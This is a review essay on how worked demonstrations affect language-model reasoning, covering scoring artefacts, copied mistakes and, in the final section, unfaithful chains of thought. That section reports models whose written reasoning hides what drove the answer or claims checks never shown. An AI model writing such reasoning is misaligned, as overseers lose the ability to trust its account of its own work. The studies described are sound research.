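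The opposite test keeps the demonstrated format and reasoning fixed while changing something else. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) altered only the questions in the demonstrations. In one mathematics example, a problem about adding 7 marbles to 4 gained irrelevant details about their weight in kilograms, while the solution steps and final answer stayed correct and unchanged. Across mathematics, logic and sentiment tasks, such changes could substantially lower accuracy on ordinary questions, especially for smaller models, on harder tasks and when more demonstrations were altered. The models included recent ones from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 families. Accuracy can therefore change a lot while the demonstrated format stays the same.

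### Stronger models and the last-number rule

Most of the experiments above used models from 2022 or earlier. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether demonstrations still helped newer models, including Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. All were instruction-tuned, meaning they had extra training in following requests. Every prompt, including the zero-shot ones, told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a typeset box, so the experiment measured what demonstrations added to that instruction.

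On GSM8K, zero-shot accuracy rose above every result with demonstrations when Cheng and colleagues corrected how zero-shot answers were scored. Before the correction, the eight examples from Wei and colleagues gave consistently higher accuracy than no examples. The widely used scoring script took the last number in the output as the answer. In one zero-shot output, the model put the right answer, 6, in the box, but the script extracted 12. Cheng and colleagues changed the script to read the number in the box. Their first chart applies this change only to the zero-shot scores, so it exaggerates the zero-shot advantage, but their later comparisons apply it to prompts with and without demonstrations.

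They also masked the demonstrations one part at a time:

1. They replaced each question with "xxx" and kept the worked answer.
2. They replaced the question and the reasoning, and kept only the closing phrase "So the answer is" with its result.
3. They replaced everything, including the closing phrase.

Accuracy fell at each stage. The demonstrations still helped somewhat when only the closing phrase remained, but once that was removed, accuracy returned to the uncorrected zero-shot level. On its own, this looks like good evidence that a complete worked example causes correct answers.

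But Cheng and colleagues scored this series with the uncorrected script. A model that sees complete examples learns to end with its answer, so the last-number rule extracts it correctly. As the examples disappear, the model may solve just as many problems but write something after the answer, which can cause the script to extract the wrong number. Cheng and colleagues interpret the decline as proof that demonstrations mainly guide formatting. The series alone doesn't establish that either, because worse reasoning would produce the same decline.

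Their later noise tests help decide between these explanations. With Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters, they damaged the solutions in the demonstrations by replacing half of the tokens with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word. They tested both traditional chains and longer ones written by two strong models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max. In most settings, on both GSM8K and MATH, the damage caused no significant loss of accuracy. The 72-billion-parameter model sometimes did slightly better with half of the tokens replaced.

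By this point in the paper, the tests apparently used the corrected script, though the paper does not say so for this one. If so, destroying the demonstrations removed their whole benefit when the answer had to be the last number, but made little difference when the program read the box. The obvious explanation is that intact demonstrations had raised *a*, the share of readable answers, but had done little for the reasoning.

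The two tests differ in more than scoring, since the masking series removed the questions as well as the solutions, while the printed examples from the noise tests keep the questions intact. Applying both scoring rules to the same saved outputs from the masking series would be a cleaner test. Still, the explanation agrees with what Pushkin and colleagues found with Qwen2.5-7B, whose gain from extra demonstrations disappeared when its answers were read leniently.

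Cheng and colleagues tried seven ways of choosing eight examples from the training data, such as picking the most complex or the most varied, and most results were no higher than the zero-shot score. Choosing complex examples sometimes beat that score, but only by about 0.2 percentage points. Solutions written by stronger models generally worked better than traditional ones, and they beat the zero-shot prompt in at least one case, when Qwen2.5-72B was tested on MATH with six examples by Qwen2.5-Max.

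The paper also argues that strong models largely ignore the demonstrations. Its evidence is that Qwen2.5-7B's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next one, were low for the demonstrations. Another of its results suggests that this claim is too strong. On GSM8K, LLaMA3.1-8B made 183 errors without demonstrations and 182 with eight, but only 91 errors were on the same questions. The demonstrations therefore changed which questions the model got wrong. Any change to a prompt can do this, so the shift doesn't show that the model learned anything from the examples.

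### Which models still benefit

Under corrected scoring, demonstrations significantly raised the accuracy of some weaker or older models, including LLaMA3.2-1B, LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B. The slightly stronger LLaMA3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without demonstrations. Because the correction should have removed any advantage from readable answers, Cheng and colleagues conclude that demonstrations give weaker models intermediate steps they struggle to produce themselves.

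That is plausible, but a rule that reads boxes may not remove the whole advantage. Weak models probably follow the written instruction to use a box less reliably, and the demonstrations, which all ended with a box, could have taught them to use one. Unless the corrected script also accepted unboxed answers, part of the improvement could still come from the script being able to read more of the answers. Applying a second reading rule or checking a sample by hand would show how large that part is.

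Whether a model benefits from demonstrations seems to depend more on its training than on its size. LLaMA2-7B gained from them, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B did not. PaLM scored 37.0% with valid chains and 16.4% with irrelevant ones. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM with additional training that included arithmetic problems solved with chains, scored about 64% with either.

Flan-PaLM still needed chains in the demonstrations, since it scored only 21.8% when they gave answers alone. Almost any kind of chain produced the full gain, because the model could already solve the problems and only had to start writing out steps. This result is the strongest support for the view that format is enough. It also suggests why demonstrations helped the Qwen2.5 models so little, since the instruction to reason step by step had already made those models write out their reasoning.

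In tests with images and text, the benefit of demonstrations also depends on how the model was trained. In *FewMMBench* (2026), instruction-tuned models gained little from four or eight demonstrations, sometimes less than the variation between runs. Other models gained far more, in some cases by at least ten percentage points. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning already teaches a model most of what it could learn from the examples.

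### Tasks the models have not practised

GSM8K and MATH are popular benchmarks, so developers may have trained models on them or on similar problems. If so, the results of Cheng and colleagues show only that demonstrations are unnecessary for a task the model has already been trained on. Cheng and colleagues think that strong models were trained on large amounts of step-by-step reasoning. Wang and colleagues made the related point in 2022 that researchers need to test models on less familiar tasks. Work from 2026 includes several such tests, but none repeats the masking experiment.

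The most useful study for separating format from reasoning is *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), which tests arithmetic with clock times and calendars. For example, when clocks go forward for daylight saving, one minute after 1:59 AM is 3:00 AM. The researchers recorded separately whether the program could extract an answer in one of the permitted forms and whether that answer exactly matched the key. They then added instructions describing the permitted forms and the conventions for clock time, but no demonstrations. The figures below show the percentages before and after they added the instructions.

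| Model and questions | Answers in a permitted form | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, computer-generated | 74.6% → 97.8% | 40.8% → 35.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, computer-generated | 51.3% → 96.4% | 17.8% → 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, computer-generated | 45.2% → 51.3% | 18.4% → 8.4% |
| Phi-4, natural wording | 54.0% → 100.0% | 28.0% → 45.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, natural wording | 56.8% → 100.0% | 12.0% → 30.2% |
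| Qwen2.5-7B, natural wording | 29.4% → 64.2% | 10.2% → 13.2% |

Better formatting did not reliably produce more correct answers. Even where formatting and the number of correct answers both improved, the gain in correct answers may have come from more answers being readable. On the naturally worded questions, Phi-4 got more answers right overall after the instructions because nearly twice as many were readable, but the share of readable answers that were correct fell from 52% to 45%.

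For some models, demonstrations did more than make answers readable. With instructions alone, Qwen2.5-7B answered 13.2% of the naturally worded questions correctly, and another 35.8% of its answers were unreadable. Adding eight demonstrations of the same type of problem raised its accuracy to 51.8%. Even if every unreadable answer had been right, its accuracy without demonstrations would have been only 49.0%. Some of the improvement could still come from giving answers in the right form, since an answer that gives only a date counts as readable even when the question requires a date and time.

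These examples contained only questions and answers, with no reasoning chains, and the models could write at most 128 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B therefore did not learn a step pattern from them. The result supports the objection that demonstrations can still improve a fairly recent model's answers when the task is unfamiliar, but it doesn't show that a reasoning format helps.

*In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) reports 98.6% to 99.7% accuracy on science problems, depending on the science, when the prompt gave the formula and full derivation for the test problem itself. The model could copy the procedure. When ten demonstrations instead gave full derivations for other types of problem in the same science, accuracy stayed below the zero-shot level. Both prompts contained written reasoning, so the difference probably came mostly from whether the procedure fitted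 the problem. The researchers warn that the demonstrations from other types of problem also changed the task and the formula, so they don't isolate the effect of format.

Worked examples can also greatly improve accuracy when a model has to plan a longer task. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) describes an agent, built on Qwen3-32B, whose prompt includes examples of how to break a problem into parts. On the SynthWorlds benchmark, the share of exactly correct answers was 32.5% with the examples, 0.6% without them, and 0.7% with a written description of the same principles instead. On PhantomWiki, it was 27.9% with the examples, 7.6% without them, and 5.2% with the description. The examples may have shown the model how to plan, how to operate the agent's software, or both. The near-zero accuracy on SynthWorlds could mean that the agent often failed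 to run properly without the examples, and a count of failed runs would help distinguish this from poor planning.

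## When copying the demonstration leads to wrong answers

A model can get an answer wrong because it copies its demonstrations faithfully, as PaLM did on the crocodile problem. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh had deliberately reduced those demonstrations to equations, but ordinary demonstrations can cause similar errors, sometimes even when every chain in them is correct. These errors are hard to catch because the outputs have the steps and the answer line that a reader would look for.

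### Accidental patterns in the answers

Demonstrations for multiple-choice questions can teach a model to prefer a letter. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) used prompts in which the answer to every demonstration was A. According to a summary in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), the model becomes more likely to answer A, but its chain does not reflect this influence. A reader who sees only the output can't tell that the chain is unfaithful. Someone who controls the prompt can reorder the options and check whether the model stays with the same option or the same letter. The error rate understates how often this preference determines the answer, because A is sometimes right.

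Qiu and colleagues tested examples that were all correct but shared a misleading pattern. The task was to label sentences, such as remarks about films, as positive or negative, and the prompt had 32 labelled examples without reasoning chains. The researchers changed "I can say" to "I can't say" in the examples and changed the labels to match, so each example was still correct. With all 32 edited, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 98.2% to 66.0%, and Llama-2-7B's fell from 96.4% to 56.9%. Replacing examples with neutral statements, such as "The sun rises in the east", did only mild harm.

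Qiu and colleagues suggest that the models treated the reversal of meaning as part of the task and applied it to sentences without a negation. Accuracy hardly changed for the largest models in the newer Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 families, but the smaller ones still lost some.

### Repeating a misreading

A model can also copy its own mistakes. In *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) wanted to avoid writing chains by hand, so they had text-davinci-002 solve other questions from the same test with "Let's think step by step" and used its solutions as demonstrations. On MultiArith, accuracy was 82.8% when the demonstrations used the eight questions most similar to the new one and 86.2% when they used eight random questions.

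In one example, a chef needs to cook 15 potatoes and has already cooked 8. Each takes 9 minutes, so the rest will take 7 × 9 = 63 minutes. The similar demonstrations asked the same question with different numbers. One had 13 potatoes, 5 of them already cooked, at 6 minutes each. Its chain correctly calculated that the other 8 would take 48 minutes, but then added the 30 minutes already spent and answered 78. The model made the same mistake on the new question, writing "8*9+7*9=135". With random demonstrations it answered 63, even though one of them, about the cost of a restaurant meal, was also wrong.

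The answer of 135 would pass Yang and colleagues' adherence test, and even the arithmetic is right. The model has answered a different question.

To measure how common such errors were, Zhang and colleagues took the 128 of 600 MultiArith questions that the model got wrong with no demonstrations. The model still got 46.9% of them wrong with similar demonstrations, compared with 25.8% with random ones. They call this "misleading by similarity". The phrase is a little strong, because similar demonstrations gave a higher overall score than none (82.8% against 78.7%) and may only have failed to help on some of the 128 questions.

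The model's mistakes were also concentrated in certain kinds of question. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the questions into eight groups by similarity, the model failed on 52.3% of one group. The demonstrations retrieved for a new question from that group were therefore likely to include several with the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues' method, Auto-CoT, takes one question from each group, so a group with many mistakes supplies only one of the eight demonstrations.

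Demonstrating with similar questions did not lower accuracy when people had written the chains. On GSM8K and AQuA, whose training questions come with written solutions, similar questions gave 48.0% and 39.7% accuracy, against 47.6% and 36.2% for random ones. The difference on GSM8K is tiny, but at least for this model, the harm from similar questions seems to have come from errors in the chains.

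### A method that does not fit the new problem

With reasoning models, even correct chains for similar problems can do harm. For each test question, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, searched 114,000 solved problems for the most similar ones and put DeepSeek-R1's full solutions in the prompt. They tested three Qwen3 models and two smaller DeepSeek models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained on R1's chains.

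All five did worse with demonstrations than without them, on both AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond:

| Demonstrations | Loss on AIME 2025 | Loss on GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | roughly 6 to 16 points | 1 to 5 points |
| 3 | up to 35 points | 4 to 8 points |

AIME has only 30 problems, so a loss of 6 percentage points means about two more wrong answers, and a loss of 35 means ten or eleven. Averaging over five runs reduces the effect of random sampling, but not the effect of having so few problems. Still, five models are unlikely to lose accuracy on two tests by chance.

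One explanation from Wang and Liang's team is that the model treats a similar problem as the same problem and copies steps from it. Their example is a question about eight-digit numbers that use the digits 1 to 8 once each and are divisible by 22. The demonstration also used the digits 1 to 8, but it asked for the smallest difference between two four-digit numbers. Its reasoning split the digits into two groups with sums of around 18. The model carried this over and concluded that the digits in the odd positions and the even positions must each add up to 18.

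Wang and Liang's team present this as a mistaken copy, but the conclusion is true. A number is divisible by 11 when the two sums differ by a multiple of 11, including zero. Because the digits add up to 36, the difference must be even, so it can only be 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would require sums of 29 and 7, but four different nonzero digits add up to at least 10. So both sums must be 18.

The model omitted the condition that the last digit must be even, which rules out exactly half of the arrangements divisible by 11. But the demonstration didn't obviously cause this omission, so the example is weaker evidence of harmful copying than it first appears.

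Their other explanation is that the model fails to extract the useful strategy from a demonstration and apply it. In a problem about 16 chairs in a row, nobody may sit between two other people. The demonstration turned a different rule into a list of forbidden pairs (A and B, B and C, and so on). The same strategy would have produced a list of forbidden groups of three chairs. Instead, the model assumed that no two people could sit next to each other, which rules out valid arrangements, such as one in which people take chairs 1 and 2 and leave chair 3 empty.

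In a physics example, the model got the wrong answer because it copied too little. The demonstration calculates an unstable particle's lifetime at rest, lengthens that lifetime to allow for the particle's speed, and then calculates how far it travels before it decays. The new problem required the same three steps, but the model skipped the second and got a distance that was too short. Wang and Liang's team illustrate both kinds of error but do not count them, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from copying too closely.

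They did try to find out at what stage the harm occurs. For a question *x* and demonstrations *D*, they split the probability of a chain *z* and answer *y* into two parts:

p(z, y | x, D) = p(z | x, D) × p(y | x, z, D).

A demonstration can distort either the model's reasoning chain or its final answer. The researchers let the model write its chain with one demonstration in view, then removed the demonstration and had the model answer from the question and the chain alone. On both tests, accuracy was higher than when the demonstration stayed in view throughout, but lower than with no demonstrations. This suggests that the demonstration did some of its harm while the model was writing the answer, and probably did the rest while it was writing the chain.

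A more elaborate procedure turned the loss into a gain. The model first compared the two problems, then listed ideas that might carry over, and finally solved the new problem without seeing the demonstrated chain. On AIME 2025, this procedure raised the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy from 42.0% with no demonstrations to 48.0%. But a majority vote over three ordinary attempts reached 46.7%, so most of the improvement may have come from the extra computation.

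### Procedures that fail on longer problems

A demonstrated method that suits a new problem can still fail when the problem is longer than the examples. Stechly and colleagues tested this with plans for stacking blocks. In the simplest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack in a given order, so the model only has to identify the bottom block and add the others one at a time. The demonstrations explained each move for stacks of two and three blocks, and the test included stacks of up to 20. A program scored each plan by checking every move.

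GPT-4 solved 3.8% of 261 block-stacking problems without demonstrations and 59.3% with demonstrations written specifically for such problems. Its accuracy fell steeply as the stacks grew, although the demonstrated procedure works for a stack of any height. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the model was matching patterns and had not learned the procedure.

They also write that only their most specific prompt came close to keeping this improvement, but their own results partly contradict this. GPT-4 scored 51.3% on the same problems with another prompt, which demonstrated a general method of taking all the stacks apart and rebuilding them. Claude 3 Opus did better with the general method than with the specific one (37.1% against 24.5%).

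The task of joining the last letters of words shows most clearly what the model copied. With demonstrated chains, GPT-4-Turbo did well on short lists of words, but on longer lists it was no more accurate than without them. Its answers still tended to contain the right letters, but in the wrong order or number. The model did better on coin flips, making no errors with up to four flips and first dropping below 90% accuracy at 31.

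Models also failed on long arithmetic expressions, and Stechly and colleagues argue that these failures did not come from small errors adding up. Their evidence is that five models each solved all 118 one-digit calculations that have a one-digit result. But simplifying a long expression also involves copying the remaining terms and tracking the brackets, and errors could still add up in those steps.

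*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) reports a related failure on the Game of 24, a puzzle that involves combining four numbers to make 24. Given worked examples, leading models of the time wrote responses in the same style but often failed to find a solution. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the demonstrated chains, which move from one step to the next without backtracking, and the puzzle, which requires trying several routes and abandoning most of them. A model that copies these chains has no example of how to recover from a bad first step.

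The block-stacking results come from older models, so they are weak evidence of how well current models can plan. Reasoning models, in particular, learn during training to backtrack, so they don't rely only on a demonstration to solve a long problem.

### Competing explanations for the harm to reasoning models

The losses that Wang and Liang's team measured might have come from the extra text distracting the models rather than from copying, although other experiments make this less likely. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine reasoning models partway through chains that had led to right answers, changed the text and let the models continue. When the change was an inserted Wikipedia paragraph, the models mostly recovered and answered correctly. Recovering could make the chains much longer, by 167%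 on average for QwQ-32B.

A demonstration is harder to dismiss than a Wikipedia paragraph because it looks relevant. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the demonstrations most similar to the test question gave lower accuracy than the least similar ones on geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories. The reasoning chains came from the datasets' solutions, so the model's own repeated mistakes, as in the potato example, can't explain the result. For one question about a right-angled triangle, the retrieved solution relied on angles of 30 and 60 degrees, which the triangle in the question doesn't have.

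Chung and colleagues also replaced the chain in every demonstration with the chain from the first one, so nearly all the chains were irrelevant to their questions. With 16 demonstrations, this made no difference to Qwen3-8B and slightly helped Qwen3-14B. With 128, the models lost 1.3 and 2.5 points respectively. Obviously irrelevant reasoning did little damage, which suggests that plausible but unsuitable reasoning is more harmful.

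The demonstrations may also have done harm simply by taking up too much of the context. In the experiment by Wang and Liang's team, the chains demonstrated for AIME averaged 6,142 tokens, and the written solutions after them averaged another 751. Three demonstrations of average length would fill more than 20,000 tokens, and the researchers set a maximum context of 32,000. If that limit covered both the prompt and the output, as it usually does, the model had only about 11,000 tokens left for a competition problem, and some of its chains may have been cut off before they finished.

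The demonstrations for GPQA were about half as long, and accuracy on GPQA fell less, as expected under this explanation. The explanation accounts less well for the drop in accuracy with a single demonstration, because one demonstration would have left about 25,000 tokens.

A longer prompt does not always lower accuracy when it fits within the token limit. Chung and colleagues allowed up to 131,000 tokens, and Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry rose from 66.2% with 16 demonstrations to 73.1% with 128, while its accuracy on the detective stories fell from 76.0% to 72.7%. Chung and colleagues describe the Qwen3 models' improvement on mathematics as nearly steady, but the whole geometry gain came between 64 and 128 demonstrations.

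Demonstrations might also displace a reasoning model's own way of writing. In a related intervention, von Recum and colleagues had an ordinary language model rewrite the chain up to the interruption while keeping its content. One original chain began "Okay, so I need to solve this problem" and included a question about whether there was a simpler way. The rewritten version was a tidy explanation with no hesitation.

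Von Recum and colleagues tried seven changes to reasoning chains, including wrong steps and false facts, and rewriting the chain caused the most consistent loss of accuracy. In unaltered chains, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt, such as "let me check". Rewriting reduced this to 6.8%, and the models continued in the same assured style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of sentences. When the researchers rewrote only the first tenth of the chain, four out of five models produced chains about 60% shorter.

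Accuracy still remained fairly high. Some of the difference may arise because the rewrite also changed everything before the interruption, while the other changes affected only one step. But adding the word "Wait" after an early rewrite increased the share of logic questions that the models usually got right by about 3 percentage points, so the missing doubt seems to explain part of the harm. Nyandwi and colleagues found that doubt is more common in wrong chains. The two findings are compatible if models express more doubt on hard problems and that doubt helps them solve those problems.

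A short, confident demonstration may have the same effect as the rewrite and discourage a reasoning model from checking its work. But this doesn't explain the losses on AIME and GPQA well, because those demonstrations were R1's own chains, in the style that two of the five models had learned from. A direct test would count expressions of doubt in a model's output with and without demonstrations, and compare the effects of tidy and hesitant demonstrations.

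Some other evidence suggests that a familiar style helps. Chung and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B scored 35.6% on geometry when prompted with 16 of its own chains, all with wrong answers, but 23.6% with 16 chains from the dataset. Qwen3-14B also did better with its own chains. But Qwen3-8B did better on number theory with 16 or 32 chains from the larger Qwen3-14B than with the same number of its own.

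### Newer models and developers' advice

No study seems to have repeated the experiment by Wang and Liang's team on models released in 2026. The closest evidence comes from Qiu and colleagues, who tested four such models on logic questions with no demonstrations and with eight correct ones that included chains:

| Model | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-4B | 65.5% → 85.2% | 61.5% → 70.2% |
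| Gemma-4-31B | 90.2% → 91.5% | 87.3% → 85.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.8% → 86.9% | 73.3% → 71.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.0% → 92.1% | 82.0% → 87.1% |

Demonstrations helped in six of the eight comparisons, and the two losses were under 2 points, unlike the losses on AIME. Some of the gains may have come from answers that were easier for the program to parse. The logic questions have a similar structure, so a method demonstrated on one is likely to work on the next, whereas two competition problems that look alike may need quite different solutions.

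Results for the strongest closed models are harder to interpret. Chung and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on geometry and got about 76% with either 16 or 128 demonstrations. Reordering the 16 so that topics changed more gradually raised accuracy to 81.2%. They don't report a score without demonstrations in that comparison, so the demonstrations may have helped or hurt. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) includes prompts without demonstrations and reports that GPT-6.1-Terra benefited substantially from them, exceeding 80% with 32 examples of a pattern-completion task. But the prompt forbade any explanation, so the experiment did not test a reasoning format.

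Missing outputs can also make demonstrations look harmful. In *When 1+1 ≠ 2*, the few-shot tests of models accessed online produced 478 predictions for 500 questions with two demonstrations, 456 with four and 412 with eight. The researchers counted missing predictions as wrong, so a model whose returned predictions were all correct would score 95.6% with two demonstrations but 82.4% with eight.

Some developers recommend starting without demonstrations. Wang and Liang's team note that DeepSeek tested R1 without them because it was concerned that they could lower accuracy. The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says* reports similar advice for OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, which is to begin with no examples, add them if necessary, and leave out the phrase "think step by step". OpenAI's more recent *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends describing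 the desired outcome and letting the model choose an efficient way to reach it. Pushkin and colleagues found that ordinary models do not always need demonstrations either, as did Cheng and colleagues.

Anthropic is more favourable to examples. Its *Prompting best practices*, now maintained for models that include Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, says that a few well-made examples improve accuracy and consistency, and recommends varying them so that Claude does not pick up "unintended patterns". Having A as the answer to every demonstration would be one such pattern. Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering for 2026* adds that examples are not always necessary and that newer models pay very close attention to the details of examples. If so, a careless detail may matter more with a newer model.

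Anthropic's and OpenAI's advice conflicts less than it seems to. Anthropic recommends examples mainly to control format, tone and structure, while OpenAI is concerned about prompts that dictate how the model should solve the problem. A demonstration for a reasoning model could show the form of the final answer and leave the method open. With a model that does not reason before it answers, the same demonstration could suppress the intermediate steps, as it may have done in the DeepSEA tests.

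## What a well-formed chain tells its reader

A reader can't tell from a single output whether the demonstrations helped or misled the model. The output contains a series of steps and an answer line. Even when every step is correct, the answer line may not state the result of the steps, and the model may not have found its answer by working through them, though readers naturally assume both.

### When the answer line contradicts the steps

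In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) used logic problems whose steps a program can check. Each problem defines an operator, which takes two true-or-false values and returns one, and the task is to find the result of applying it several times in a row. The number of applications is the problem's depth. The nine operators included familiar ones such as AND, new ones such as TARN (true only when both inputs are false), and ZENT, which is the familiar XOR under an invented name.

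Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors on 450 problems of depth seven. In all 31, it worked through the steps correctly, reached True, and then answered False. It never made the opposite mistake. Eight of the errors involved the ordinary IF-THEN operator, so unfamiliar names can't be the whole explanation. When a problem mixed several operators, 17 of 19 errors had the same form. At depth eight, Claude made only five errors on 450 problems. Rao and colleagues suggest that the model becomes more cautious with longer chains, but they did not test this.

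These errors are easy to catch. Rao and colleagues showed each of the 31 chains to Claude in a new conversation and asked what value the last step computed. Claude answered correctly for all 31, and GPT-4o for 30.

A prompt with a more rigid format also prevented the errors. On a fresh set of 300 problems, Claude made 34 errors with the ordinary prompt and none with a prompt that made it look up a row of the operator's table at every step. The second prompt's template also ended with a line for the final answer, while the ordinary prompt asked for only True or False, so it is unclear which change prevented the errors.

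A reader who finds a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer has to work the problem again, because either one could be wrong. In these logic problems the steps were right. *CORA* (2026), which tested models on questions about images, found that when the two disagreed, the answer line was right more often than the answer the reasoning implied. It attributes this to training that rewards right answers and leaves the reasoning largely unsupervised. *Beg to Differ* (2025) counted mismatches only among right answers. In one comparison, 8.75% of Llama-3.3-70B's right answers about public relations did not match their reasoning.

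Recent models also write chains that do not support their answers. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) found such chains in every combination of model and safety test it examined, and found more on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended ones. On one multiple-choice test, the most common fault in Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains was reasoning too thin to have produced the answer. A fixed answer format may lead a model to write perfunctory reasoning, although the multiple-choice and open-ended tests also used different questions.

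### What models rely on when they read a chain

Sometimes the reader is another model, which has to check the chain or extract its answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) tested whether models reading a finished chain rely on its steps or on its answer line. The experiment used four versions of each GSM8K chain, combining right or wrong reasoning with a right or wrong answer line. A program made the reasoning wrong by swapping arithmetic operations and changing numbers. The model read the question and the chain, then gave its own answer. The table shows how often that answer was right.

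| Model and reasoning | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, right reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, wrong reasoning | 95% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B, right reasoning | 100% | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B, wrong reasoning | 99% | 5% |

Corrupting the reasoning lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by only 5 percentage points when the answer line was correct, while corrupting the answer line lowered it by 60 points when the reasoning was correct. The reasoning still had some influence, since correct steps raised accuracy from 2% to 40% when the answer line was wrong.

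Garcia gave more models the version with right steps and a wrong answer line:

| Model | Gave the right answer | Followed the wrong line |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27% | 73% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94% | 1% |

Size matters, but less than it appears to here, because the two 7B models were given a more forceful wrong ending than Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-32B were. With the milder ending, Qwen2.5-7B followed the wrong line 59% of the time. The two 14B models also differ a good deal from each other, so size is not the only influence.

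The position of the wrong answer mattered too. When Garcia moved the answer from the end of the chain to a header above the question, Qwen2.5-7B followed it only 2% of the time.

All of this concerns reading a chain, but writing one seems to work differently. Garcia had Qwen2.5-3B write its own solutions, stopped it after each step and asked for the answer. Accuracy was 1.5% before any steps, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% with the complete solution. The model evidently needed its steps to reach the answer. Yet when it later read its own chains with a wrong answer line attached, it gave that wrong answer 69% of the time.

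Anyone using a small model to check a chain should therefore delete the answer line first, or ask about the steps directly, as Rao and colleagues did. The same tendency may explain why the model rarely corrected a mistake in the second turn of Pushkin and colleagues' experiment, since it could repeat the answer it had already written.

### Chains that justify an answer reached another way

A chain's steps can agree perfectly with its answer line without showing how the model chose its answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for such chains by asking questions in reversed pairs. In one pair, the first question is whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and the second is whether the salt flat is south of the river. The correct answers are no and yes.

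Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, typically on the grounds that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. It also answered no to the second question in 126 of 200 attempts, where its reasoning was that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. Each chain looks reasonable on its own, so a reader can notice the inconsistency only by seeing both.

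Arcuschin and colleagues built 4,834 such pairs and collected ten answers to each question from 15 models. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

1. Accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. The model leaned towards yes or towards no, by at least 5 points, on the whole group of similar questions.
3. The question it did worse on was the one whose right answer went against that leaning.

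The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. These are shares of question pairs, so they don't give the chance that a particular chain is unfaithful.

Another explanation is that reversing a question changes which facts the model recalls. In a median of 52% of unfaithful pairs per model, the facts changed but the line of argument did not, as when a model gave the same film two release dates. In 18%, only the argument changed, which faulty recall can't explain. The lowest rates deserve some caution because Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their pairs are still ambiguous.

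In these pairs the model usually gets one of the two questions wrong. Arcuschin and colleagues also found poor chains accompanying right answers in 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers *n* the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered that only *n* = 1 works. For larger *n*, it tried one set of numbers with *n* = 2, which failed, then claimed to have ruled out everything else after a "careful examination of the constraints" that does not appear in the chain. Its example for *n* = 1 is also wrong, because a = 3, b = 3 and c = 2 make the left side 15 and the right side 8, though swapping b and c would fix it.

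When given this chain in a separate conversation, Claude identified the leap as invalid. For each of the three developers tested, reasoning models used such shortcuts in a smaller share of their correct answers than ordinary models did.

Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for discounting an unreliable output than for certifying a correct one. Their examples fit this conclusion. A reader who spots the gap in the Putnam proof has good reason to reject the proof, even though its answer is correct.

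Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, measured how often faithful chains and right answers go together. Two experts labelled chains by four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on logic, algebra, common misconceptions and biology:

| Chain | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judged faithful | 605 | 189 |
| Judged unfaithful | 185 | 204 |

Answers were right in 76% of the chains judged faithful and 48% of the others. The correlation between faithfulness and correctness is 0.286, which Shen and colleagues call "only weak association". A chain judged faithful has a likelihood ratio of 1.6 for a correct answer. Some of this association may come from pooling different tasks.

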